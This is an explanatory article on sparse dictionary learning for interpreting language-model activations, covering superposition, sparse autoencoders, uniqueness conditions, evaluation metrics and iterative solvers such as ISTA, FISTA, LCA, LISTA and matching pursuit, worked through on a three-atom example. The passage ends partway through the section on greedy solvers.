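# Sparse dictionary learning algorithms for interpreting neural network activations

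## The problem: writing a dense activation as a sum of a few features

Sparse dictionary learning methods write a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, apply these methods to activation vectors. An activation vector x is the list of d numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input position, such as one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. In language models, d is often in the thousands, nearly all of the entries are non-zero, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

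In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. With d features or fewer, the directions could all be perpendicular, and each feature could be read without interference from the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions, using directions that were not all perpendicular. They called this superposition, but said it was very unclear how much of it carried over to real networks.

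In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The two are stored in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers half, however small p is. The method works because the features are rarely on and the decoder is non-linear.

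Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so the evidence that its activations are sparse sums of features is indirect. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) fitted sparse decompositions to several small language models and scored how few features each activation needed. Token embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian noise, and every layer of the four BERT models they tried also counted as sparse. They note that the test can miss sparsity when the true features far outnumber the dimensions, because the sum of those features starts to look Gaussian. A single direction also describes some features poorly. Representations of days and months, for example, seem to lie on circles, although Shi and colleagues call that interpretation contested. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that sparse coding can still find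 the local structure of such features.

### The model and its two tasks

In symbols, the hypothesis is

x ≈ Dz.

The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and N columns, and N is usually larger than d. Each column is an atom, a candidate feature direction of length 1. The vector z is the sparse code, which holds N weights, all but a few of them zero. The atoms with non-zero weights form the support of the code, and the number of atoms in the support is the code's L0. The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the activation x that the sum leaves out. Many versions also require non-negative weights, on the view that a feature cannot be present to a negative degree.

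Both D and z are unknown, and O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat them as separate tasks. Sparse inference takes the dictionary as given and finds the code for one activation; an algorithm that does this is a solver. Dictionary learning takes a large collection of activations and finds the dictionary. The classical approach does both by minimising, over the dictionary and all the codes together,

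Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ).

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Classical algorithms hold D fixed and solve for each activation's code separately, then hold the codes fixed and fit D by least squares, and repeat. The atoms must keep length 1, because otherwise an algorithm could make every atom ten times longer and every weight ten times smaller, which would lower the penalty without making the codes sparser.

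Learning the dictionary and finding an activation's weights in it can fail separately. If the dictionary is wrong, even a perfect solver returns precise weights for meaningless directions. A poor solver picks the wrong atoms even when the dictionary is right.

The sum treats every activation as unrelated to its neighbours. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the objective unchanged. They argue that this helps to explain why one visual concept is often spread over several atoms, since adjacent patches usually belong to the same object and the objective does not reward representing them similarly.

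### Why the exact problem is hard, and three ways round it

For a given dictionary, the problem one would like to solve is

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖z‖₀ is the L0 of the code and k is the largest number of active atoms one will accept. Without the limit the problem is easy and useless, because with N larger than d infinitely many codes can reproduce the same x exactly. With the limit, everything turns on the support. Least squares gives the best weights for any support at once, but there are about 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 32 atoms out of 16,384, and no known shortcut works for every dictionary. The problem is NP-hard: no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and few computer scientists expect to find one. That is a statement about the worst case, and for well-behaved dictionaries fast methods do find the exact answer.

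One way round the difficulty is to replace the count of active atoms with the L1 penalty and minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This function is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and simple iterative methods that adjust all N weights together converge to one. However, the penalty also makes the weights of the correct atoms too small.

Greedy selection still measures sparsity by counting atoms, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best support. The solver picks the atom that best matches x, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the residual until it has k atoms or the residual is small enough. It never compares whole supports, so an early mistake can affect every later choice.

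The remaining route skips the search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with an encoder that computes the code in one pass and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from it. Its original form uses a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

The matrix W and the vector b are learned. The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

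z = TopK(Wx + b).

In both cases the decoder computes the reconstruction Dz + c, where c is a learned offset. Gradient descent trains W, b, D and c together on many activations to minimise reconstruction error. The ReLU version needs an L1 penalty to make its codes sparse, while k directly sets the sparsity in the TopK version. After training, computing a code takes one matrix multiplication and a fast selection step.

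Amortised inference uses one learned encoder for every input instead of running a new optimisation for each. The encoder's codes may be worse than the best codes for the same dictionary, and the difference is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero in general for a ReLU-type encoder. One argument for accepting the gap is that the network may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative solver can find, since its layers do little more than apply a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to Bricken and colleagues, and after them to Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test it.

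Per-input solvers came first. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 as an account of how the visual cortex might represent natural images. Arora and colleagues later wrote word embeddings as sparse sums of elementary meanings. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They used non-negative sparse coding to fit a single dictionary to word vectors from many layers, and called its atoms transformer factors. The superposition results of 2022 gave researchers a reason to look for more directions than dimensions. Around the end of that year, researchers began trying a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty as a lower-compute substitute for the classical algorithms. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues,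 reported interpretable features from such autoencoders on language models. Most later interpretability work also used autoencoders, although Deng and colleagues still used an iterative solver in 2023.

### When a sparse code is unique

A solver can recover the true code only if no other sparse code gives the same activation. Spreading the atoms out does not ensure this. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another are as far apart as three directions can be, but they add up to zero. An input with all three features equally active therefore produces the same activation as an input with none, and no method can distinguish the two.

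If two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, give the same x, then their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and D maps it to zero. So every code with at most k active atoms is unique exactly when no set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. Checking this on a large dictionary is typically intractable, so theorists work with stronger conditions that imply it.

The simplest test for uniqueness uses coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Suppose a combination of s atoms with non-zero weights sums to zero, and let hᵢ be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product with atom i gives |hᵢ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|hᵢ|, so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with k active atoms is therefore unique whenever 2k < 1 + 1/μ. Coherence takes only pairwise comparisons to compute, but the guarantee is weak. By the Welch bound, N atoms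 in d dimensions have μ of at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the sizes of one synthetic benchmark in the survey by Shi and colleagues, this minimum is 0.035, so even for an ideal dictionary the test guarantees uniqueness for at most 14 active atoms.

The restricted isometry property asks for something stronger than pairwise separation and promises more in return. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ below 1, if

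(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. The dictionary then roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes and cannot send one of them to zero. At order 2k this makes every code with k active atoms unique, and with a small enough δ, minimising the L1 norm subject to Dz = x finds that code exactly. Random Gaussian dictionaries have the property with high probability once d is around k log(N/k), up to a constant factor. The number of dimensions then grows in proportion to the number of active features and only logarithmically with the size of the dictionary.

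Reading features off linearly requires more dimensions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) describes linear decoding as a single step: take the inner product of x with each atom and look for a threshold that separates active features from inactive ones. Each active feature interferes with the readings of the others, and scaling x up does not help, since signal and interference grow by the same factor. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that about k² log N dimensions are enough for a fixed linear readout to be accurate on every input with k active features. With that many dimensions, the atoms can be chosen so that all their overlaps are below ε/k, and k of them together then change a reading by at most ε. They also proved that, within limits on k and ε, the number of dimensions cannot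 be much smaller than k²/log k · log(N/k), even if the readout directions differ from the atoms.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) estimates that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, so on these figures it holds enough information to recover the concepts, but a linear probe cannot recover them.

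Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. This matters little for the non-linear case, because the constant came out near 2 in their simulations, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions, still well under 4,096. The 20,000 figure illustrates how the formula grows but is not a proven minimum. With a million features and 100 active, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues holds only for errors above roughly 2.2, and because feature values lie between −1 and 1, a readout that always returned zero would stay within that error.

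The contrast matters for autoencoders because a ReLU encoder is a linear readout with a bias and an activation function added. Garg and colleagues extend their bound to this case. They show that the bias and activation function do not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store when the task is to classify binary features correctly on every sparse input. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU made a large difference, because the score there was an average over inputs and the ReLU reader was wrong only on rare ones.

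All of these guarantees require a known dictionary with the right properties. The dictionary of a trained network is unknown, and nobody has shown that it resembles a random matrix, so the theorems may not apply. The dictionary itself must also be recovered. Classical results show that this is possible when the codes are sparse enough and combine atoms in varied enough ways, but accurate reconstruction alone does not show that the correct dictionary has been found.

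### How researchers score a decomposition

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers judge decompositions by a handful of measures, most of them indirect.

L0 is the number of active atoms for one input or, more often, the average of that number over many inputs. It counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 1, and Deng and colleagues found on synthetic data that it overestimates the true number of active features. When the number of features was low, they got a more accurate estimate by dividing the sum of the absolute weights by the largest weight.

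Explained variance is the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Researchers usually plot it against L0, since more active atoms nearly always buy more of it. It is the easiest measure to compute, and it can mislead badly. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a learned atom close to them, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses. Braun and colleagues found an autoencoder with 593 atoms clustered around one high-variance direction that, after the first token, had almost no effect on the model's output.

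Language-model loss recovered tests the effect on behaviour. One runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, measures its prediction loss, and compares:

(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original).

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and a score of 0 means it predicts no better than with the activation removed. Some papers remove the activation by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its average, so their scores are not comparable.

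When the true features are known (in practice, only in synthetic data), the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) directly measures how well they are recovered. An assignment algorithm pairs each true feature with one learned feature to get the best overall match, and the MCC is the average absolute correlation over the pairs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. O'Neill and colleagues apply the MCC to both the codes and the atoms. The distinction matters because Chanin found that the L0 that gives the best-matching atoms differs from the one that gives the best-matching activity.

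On real models, researchers use sparse probing as a substitute test. They take a labelled concept, such as the topic of a news story, and test whether one or a few entries of the code can predict the label. A high score shows that the concept can be read from those entries, but not that the model uses it. The scores also depend less on learning than one would hope. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder or the atoms at their random starting values, or kept the atoms close to those values, and these controls still scored 0.69 on single-entry probing, compared with 0.72 for full training.

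The other terms describe ways a dictionary can go wrong. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific atom already includes its direction. An atom for "begins with S" may have zero weight on the word "short", because the atom for "short" already contains the first-letter direction. Sparsity encourages this, since using one combined atom is sparser than using two separate ones. Bussmann and colleagues reduced first-letter absorption on Google's Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 by training nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. This lowered explained variance by two percentage points. In feature splitting, several narrow atoms replace one broad feature. This is not always an error, because the narrow versions may also be real features, but it makes the number of atoms in a dictionary a poor guide to the number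 of features in the network.

Dead atoms, which never become active, take up memory and contribute nothing. They rarely recover by themselves because they get almost no training signal. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of atoms die in wide autoencoders without countermeasures. With countermeasures, they kept the share to 7 per cent in an autoencoder with 16 million atoms trained on GPT-4's activations. In an Anthropic dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of the 34 million atoms were live.

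### A three-atom example

The solvers are easiest to compare on a case small enough to work by hand. Take three atoms in three dimensions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)

Each has length 1, up to rounding. The first two are perpendicular, and d₃ has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. The activation is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1, 0), so the true code has weights 1, 1 and 0, and its L0 is 2.

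This example has no superposition because there are as many dimensions as atoms, and since the three atoms are linearly independent, no other code reproduces x exactly. The difficulty is that the atoms overlap. Their coherence is 0.6, which makes 1 + 1/μ about 2.7, so the coherence condition covers only codes with a single active atom. Given x and the three atoms, a solver has to find that d₃ should have no weight, even though it points partly along both of the correct atoms.

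## Iterative solvers that use an L1 penalty

With the dictionary D fixed, an L1 solver looks for the code that minimises

F(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The ½ cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. Many papers leave it out, and λ must then be twice as large to give the same code. F is awkward to minimise because the best weight for an atom depends on the weights of the atoms it overlaps with, and because the penalty has a kink at zero. Ordinary gradient descent tends to step back and forth across the kink without settling on weights that are exactly zero.

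### The ISTA step

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) deals with both problems by minimising, at each iteration, a simpler function that lies above F. Let zₜ be the code after t iterations and rₜ = x − Dzₜ its residual. The gradient of the error term at zₜ is −Dᵀrₜ, so its entry for an atom is minus the inner product of that atom with the residual. If L is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, then every code z satisfies

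½‖x − Dz‖² ≤ ½‖rₜ‖² − (z − zₜ)ᵀDᵀrₜ + (L/2)‖z − zₜ‖².

The two sides are equal at z = zₜ. The right-hand side never multiplies two different weights together, so once λ‖z‖₁ is added, the problem splits into N separate problems with one unknown each:

minimise (L/2)(zᵢ − uᵢ)² + λ|zᵢ|, where u = zₜ + Dᵀrₜ/L.

The vector u is the point that a plain gradient step of size 1/L would reach. If the best zᵢ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives zᵢ = uᵢ − λ/L. If it is negative, the answer is uᵢ + λ/L. When uᵢ lies within λ/L of zero, neither formula gives a number of the right sign, and the minimum is at exactly zero. Soft-thresholding covers all these cases in one function:

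S(u, θ) = sign(u) · max(|u| − θ, 0).

One ISTA iteration is therefore a gradient step on the error followed by soft-thresholding of every entry:

zₜ₊₁ = S(zₜ + Dᵀrₜ/L, λ/L).

In *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (2004), Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol derived the step from a surrogate function of this kind and proved that the codes converge to a minimiser from any starting point. Each new code minimises an upper bound on F that equals F at the previous code, so the objective never increases, as Beck and Teboulle note in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (2009).

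If the weights must be non-negative, soft-thresholding becomes ReLU(u − θ). Starting from a code of all zeros, the first ISTA iteration then gives ReLU((Dᵀx − λ)/L). A ReLU autoencoder's encoder computes the same formula when W = Dᵀ/L and every entry of b is −λ/L, although training can find a better W and b.

### Step size and stopping

The step size is 1/L, and the fastest safe choice for L in this derivation is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which measures how sharply the error can curve. For N atoms of length 1 in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to N and at most d of them are non-zero, so the largest is at least N/d. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, it is at least 7.1, and the step is at most 0.14. If every atom also has an inner product of 0.1 with the same unit vector, the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.01 × 16,384, or about 164, and the step falls below 0.007.

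Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD without computing the others, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by DᵀD. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026), which compares solvers on images, used ten such multiplications. Beck and Teboulle also describe backtracking, in which the solver starts from a guess for L and raises it by a fixed factor until the upper bound holds at the new code.

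A stopping test can use the conditions that hold at the minimum, where the inner product of each atom with the residual equals λ times the sign of the atom's weight if the atom is active, and lies between −λ and λ if it is inactive. The solver already computes these inner products at each iteration, so it can check the conditions with little extra computation and stop when the largest violation falls below a tolerance. Another common test stops the solver when the code barely changes between iterations, but this can also happen when progress is slow. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014), which reviews the wider family of methods that includes ISTA, warns that performance depends heavily on details such as the step size, stopping rule and starting point.

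The example from the previous section shows the danger. There x = d₁ + d₂, and d₃ has an inner product of 0.6 with each of the two true atoms. By symmetry the minimiser has the form (a, a, c), and if all three weights are positive the optimality conditions are

a + 0.6c = 1 − λ and 1.2a + c = 1.2 − λ.

At λ = 0.1 the solution is a = 0.857 and c = 0.071. The penalty keeps both true atoms but makes their weights too small, and it adds a little of the wrong atom. With a step of 1/1.849, where 1.849 is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, ISTA approaches the solution from zero as follows.

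| Iterations | Weights of d₁ and d₂ | Weight of d₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.487 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.545 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 0.686 | 0.314 |
| 50 | 0.852 | 0.079 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.071 |

The wrong atom, d₃, starts with the largest weight. No weight changes by more than 0.04 between the second and third iterations, yet the weight of d₃ is still 0.44 above its final value. A researcher who stopped after ten iterations would report a third feature with nearly half the strength of the real ones, and most of that strength would come from stopping too soon.

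### Momentum

FISTA, the fast version that Beck and Teboulle introduced, takes the same thresholded gradient step but starts it from a different point. It first moves beyond the current code in the direction of the last change:

yₜ₊₁ = zₜ + ((mₜ − 1)/mₜ₊₁)(zₜ − zₜ₋₁), with m₁ = 1 and mₜ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4mₜ²))/2.

The next code is the ISTA step applied at yₜ₊₁. The factor multiplying the last change starts at 0, rises to 0.28 and then 0.43, and approaches 1, so the solver speeds up when successive steps point in the same direction. This adds a few operations per weight, which is negligible compared with the products with D.

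Beck and Teboulle proved a guarantee for each method. Writing z* for a minimiser and z₀ for the starting code, ISTA satisfies

F(zₜ) − F(z*) ≤ L‖z₀ − z*‖² / (2t),

and FISTA satisfies

F(zₜ) − F(z*) ≤ 2L‖z₀ − z*‖² / (t + 1)².

To make the guaranteed error a hundred times smaller, ISTA needs a hundred times as many iterations, while FISTA needs only about ten times as many. Both methods often converge faster than these worst-case bounds. On the three-atom example, ISTA's remaining error shrinks by 8 per cent per iteration after the first, and it would shrink faster if the atoms overlapped less.

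After ten iterations on that example, FISTA reaches (0.811, 0.811, 0.136), while ISTA reaches (0.686, 0.686, 0.314). At the thirteenth iteration, momentum pushes the weight of d₃ below its final value, to 0.056, and the objective rises slightly. A variant called monotone FISTA prevents such rises by keeping the previous code whenever the new one would increase the objective.

Beck and Teboulle compared FISTA with ISTA on blurred photographs. On one, FISTA reached a lower objective in 100 iterations than ISTA did in 1,000. In another test, with no noise and a known answer, FISTA took 275 iterations to match ISTA's result after 10,000. The blurring made these problems extremely ill-conditioned (some eigenvalues were close to zero). Momentum helps most on such problems, so the gain on a language model's dictionary could be smaller. FISTA has still become a common choice for activations. Deng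 and colleagues used a similar procedure for their sparsity measurements, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA itself on activations from two language models.

### One weight at a time

Coordinate descent avoids the step size altogether. It holds every weight but one fixed and solves for the remaining one exactly. If r is the current residual and atom i has length 1, the new weight is

zᵢ ← S(zᵢ + dᵢᵀr, λ).

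Adding back the old zᵢ gives the atom's inner product with the residual computed without that atom's contribution. The solver then updates the residual and moves to the next atom, so each update accounts for all earlier changes in the same sweep.

On the example, a first sweep that starts with d₁ gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.02), because the two true atoms already account for most of x when the solver reaches d₃. The next sweep gives (0.888, 0.888, 0.034). If the solver visits d₃ first, the first sweep gives (0.24, 0.24, 1.1). Both orders converge to the same answer, and each later sweep reduces the remaining distance to it by 28 per cent, but visiting d₃ first leaves the solver much further away after the first sweep.

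A full sweep of coordinate descent over N atoms needs about Nd multiplications for the inner products, plus d more for every weight that changes. This count compares well with ISTA's, but the updates must happen one after another, and graphics processors are fast when they can do thousands of operations at once. Interpretability researchers who encode large batches of activations therefore have a reason to prefer ISTA and FISTA, which update all the weights together.

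### Competition and explaining away

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen published in 2008, makes the interaction between atoms explicit. Its origin is in neuroscience: Olshausen describes it in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* as a system of many neuron-like units working in parallel, in which thresholds produce inhibition that usually runs in one direction only. Each atom has an internal state uᵢ as well as a weight zᵢ = S(uᵢ, λ), and the states change over time according to

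τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z.

The term Dᵀx drives each atom by its inner product with the activation, and the term −u makes the state decay. In the last term, every active atom j lowers the state of atom i by dᵢᵀdⱼ times zⱼ, so inhibition is strongest when atom j has a large weight and overlaps closely with atom i. Subtracting the identity matrix I stops an atom from inhibiting itself. An atom below the threshold has zero weight and inhibits nothing, so inhibition usually runs one way, from active atoms to inactive ones. If two atoms have a negative inner product, an active one excites the other.

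When the states stop changing, u = z + Dᵀ(x − Dz). Combined with z = S(u, λ), this gives the same optimality conditions that ISTA satisfies, so LCA with soft-thresholding settles at a minimiser of the same F. Other thresholding functions correspond to other penalties.

In the example the inputs are 1, 1 and 1.2, so d₃ is the best single match to the activation. At the solution, d₁ and d₂ each have a weight of 0.857 and an overlap of 0.6 with d₃, so they subtract 1.03 from its state and leave 0.17. The threshold removes another 0.1, which leaves d₃ with a weight of 0.07. An atom can match the activation well and still get almost no weight because other atoms already account for the match, an effect called explaining away. ISTA makes the same subtraction through the product DᵀDz in its gradient.

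An encoder with W = Dᵀ has no such step. It would rank d₃ first, so a TopK encoder with k = 2 would return d₃ and only one of the true atoms. Training can improve W, and in this example it could recover the exact code. The three atoms are linearly independent in three dimensions, so D is invertible and W = D⁻¹ gives (1, 1, 0) in one pass. With more atoms than dimensions, no W can isolate every atom, but an iterative solver can subtract the interference from whichever atoms are active on a given input.

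### Shrinkage and refitting

Lowering λ in the example shrinks the errors, but the spurious atom d₃ stays active until λ reaches zero. Solving the two equations for a general λ gives a = 1 − 10λ/7 and c = 5λ/7, which hold for any λ up to 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1.2, d₃ is the only active atom.

This happens because using d₃ can reduce the L1 penalty. Adding a weight ε on d₃ lets the solver reduce the weight on each of the two true atoms by 0.6ε, so the sum of the weights falls by 0.2ε. This adds an error of 0.529ε in the third dimension, but the objective squares that error, so the reduction in the penalty is always larger when ε is small. At λ = 0.1, even the exact minimiser of F has the wrong support. Its objective is 0.1893, compared with 0.19 for the best code that uses only d₁ and d₂, and 0.2 for the true code.

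Counting non-zero weights therefore gives three features here instead of two. Deng and colleagues also tested dividing the sum of the weights by the largest weight, which gives 2.08 here.

Shrinkage of the correct weights is a separate effect, and it occurs even when the support is right. Let S be the support, D_S the matrix of its atoms, and s the vector of signs of their weights. The optimality conditions say that the residual must keep an inner product of λ with every active atom (up to sign), so the solver has to leave part of the activation unexplained. Solving them gives

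z_S = (least-squares weights on S) − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s.

When the atoms are perpendicular, the correction is λ, so every kept weight is too small by λ and any feature weaker than λ gets a weight of zero. Overlap between atoms changes the correction. In the example, the weights of the true atoms each fall by 0.143 rather than 0.1, while the weight of d₃ rises by 0.071. The correction depends on the support and the signs but not on the sizes of the weights, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

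Refitting corrects the weights after the L1 solver has chosen the support. It drops the penalty and solves ordinary least squares using only the atoms in S:

z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx.

In the example, the refit gives (1, 1, 0), because x is an exact sum of the first two atoms and no other combination of the three produces it. For 100 active atoms in 2,304 dimensions, a refit takes roughly 23 million multiplications, fewer than one encoder pass through a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. λ can then control how many atoms are active without also setting their strengths.

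The refit removed the spurious atom only because the example has no noise. If the activation were (1, 1, 0.05), the L1 solver would again keep all three atoms, and the refit would return (0.943, 0.943, 0.094). Least squares uses all the atoms it is given to fit the noise, and it has no penalty pushing weights to zero. The refit also cannot restore an atom that the L1 solver left out. Dropping small weights before the refit can help remove spurious atoms, but it adds another threshold to choose.

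### What the iterations cost

Each ISTA or FISTA iteration needs two products with the dictionary. Dz gives the reconstruction, and Dᵀ times the residual gives the residual's inner product with every atom. An encoder needs one product, Wx. With d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B, and N = 16,384, the dictionary size that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used on that model, one product takes 37.7 million multiplications. One iteration takes 75.5 million, and 100 iterations take 7.55 billion, 200 times as many as the encoder pass.

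This difference matters more when there are more activations to encode. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, running 100 iterations for each of a million activations would take 75 seconds. A billion activations would take about 21 hours, compared with about six minutes for the encoder. Solving for a test set is practical at this size, but solving repeatedly while training a large dictionary is much harder.

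If only 100 atoms are active, computing Dz takes 230,400 multiplications, and the total for an iteration falls by almost half. A solver can save more by computing DᵀD once for the whole dictionary. Each iteration then combines the 100 columns of DᵀD that belong to active atoms, which takes 1.6 million multiplications. However, the solver has to store DᵀD, which has 268 million entries, or about a gigabyte at 32-bit precision, and grows with the square of N. Early iterations can also have many more active atoms than the final code, which reduces the savings.

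### Learned iterations and warm starts

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a different way to save iterations in 2010. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, starts from the observation that an ISTA iteration is a linear map followed by a threshold:

zₜ₊₁ = S(Dᵀx/L + (I − DᵀD/L)zₜ, λ/L).

LISTA runs a small, fixed number of such stages and learns the matrices and thresholds from data:

zₜ₊₁ = S(Wₓx + W_z zₜ, θ).

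Setting Wₓ = Dᵀ/L, W_z = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L makes the network identical to a few iterations of ISTA, and Fujita started training from these values. Training can then adapt the stages to the activations the network will receive, so that a few stages replace many ordinary iterations. The network can be trained to match the codes from a solver run to convergence, or to minimise F directly, as Fujita did.

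Amos, in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), calls a model fully amortised if it maps the input to a solution without using the objective, and semi-amortised if it includes steps of an optimiser. An ordinary autoencoder's encoder is fully amortised, and LISTA is semi-amortised. Amos writes that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution is predictable from the input and has at most thousands of dimensions. A sparse code for a language model often has tens of thousands or more. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that LISTA's structure ties it to sparse coding with a given dictionary, whereas an autoencoder can learn any mapping that reconstructs its training data, including shortcuts that fail on new combinations of features.

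The original LISTA scales badly with dictionary size because its matrix W_z has N² entries. At N = 16,384, each stage after the first takes 268 million multiplications, about as many as seven encoder passes. ISTA avoids the N² matrix by multiplying by D and then by Dᵀ. Later versions of LISTA learn only the step sizes, or only the step sizes and thresholds, so they have far fewer parameters to train. Fujita's review of the literature describes both as performing well, the step-size-only version when the codes are sparse enough.

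A warm start leaves ISTA or FISTA unchanged but starts it from the encoder's output. Since F is convex, a solver that runs to convergence reaches the same minimum value from any start. The starting code does affect the number of iterations, because both guarantees depend on the squared distance between that code and the solution. On the three-atom example, starting from (0.9, 0.9, 0) instead of zero makes the squared distance 168 times smaller. The number of iterations that guarantees a given error is then 168 times smaller for ISTA and about 13 times smaller for FISTA.

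Fujita used small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects to compare ISTA, monotone FISTA, LISTA and a hybrid that refines LISTA's estimate with a few ISTA steps. One-stage LISTA took about 0.03 milliseconds per image on a single processor thread. The hybrid took 0.07 to 0.08 milliseconds with one refinement step and about 0.35 with seven, while 100 iterations of ISTA or monotone FISTA took several milliseconds. The hybrid had a lower loss than one-stage LISTA on all three image sets, and most of the gain came from the first few refinement steps. Adding more LISTA stages did not reliably help and sometimes made the result worse.

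These results are encouraging for warm starts, but they do not isolate the effect of the solver. Each method learned its own dictionary, so a lower loss may come from better atoms as well as better codes. Fujita's model also stacked two layers of sparse coding. The first layer had only 256 atoms for images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so the comparison did not test a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions.

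## Greedy solvers that add one feature at a time

Greedy solvers pick atoms one at a time instead of adjusting all the weights together. The user sets the number of atoms directly, and no penalty shrinks the weights. However, the basic methods have no step for removing an atom after picking it.

### Matching pursuit

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced matching pursuit to signal processing in 1993. Statisticians already had a version called projection pursuit regression, according to Tropp, in *Greed is Good* (2004). The solver starts with z = 0 and r = x, and then repeats four operations:

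1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual, Dᵀr.
2. Pick the atom i whose inner product has the largest absolute value.
3. Add dᵢᵀr to the weight zᵢ.
4. Subtract (dᵢᵀr)dᵢ, the projection of the residual onto that atom, from r.

Matching pursuit uses the coordinate-descent weight update from the previous section with λ = 0. At each step it updates the weight of the atom that reduces the error most, whereas coordinate descent goes through the atoms in turn.

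Subtracting (dᵢᵀr)dᵢ from the residual r leaves a new residual that is orthogonal to dᵢ, the atom just picked, because dᵢ has length 1 and their inner product is therefore dᵢᵀr − dᵢᵀr = 0. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared error falls by exactly (dᵢᵀr)². The error can never rise, and it shrinks to zero exponentially fast if the atoms span the space.

The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the last atom selected. If the next atom overlaps with an earlier one, subtracting it changes the residual's inner product with the earlier atom, and the solver may pick that atom again. A run of k steps can therefore end with fewer than k different atoms.

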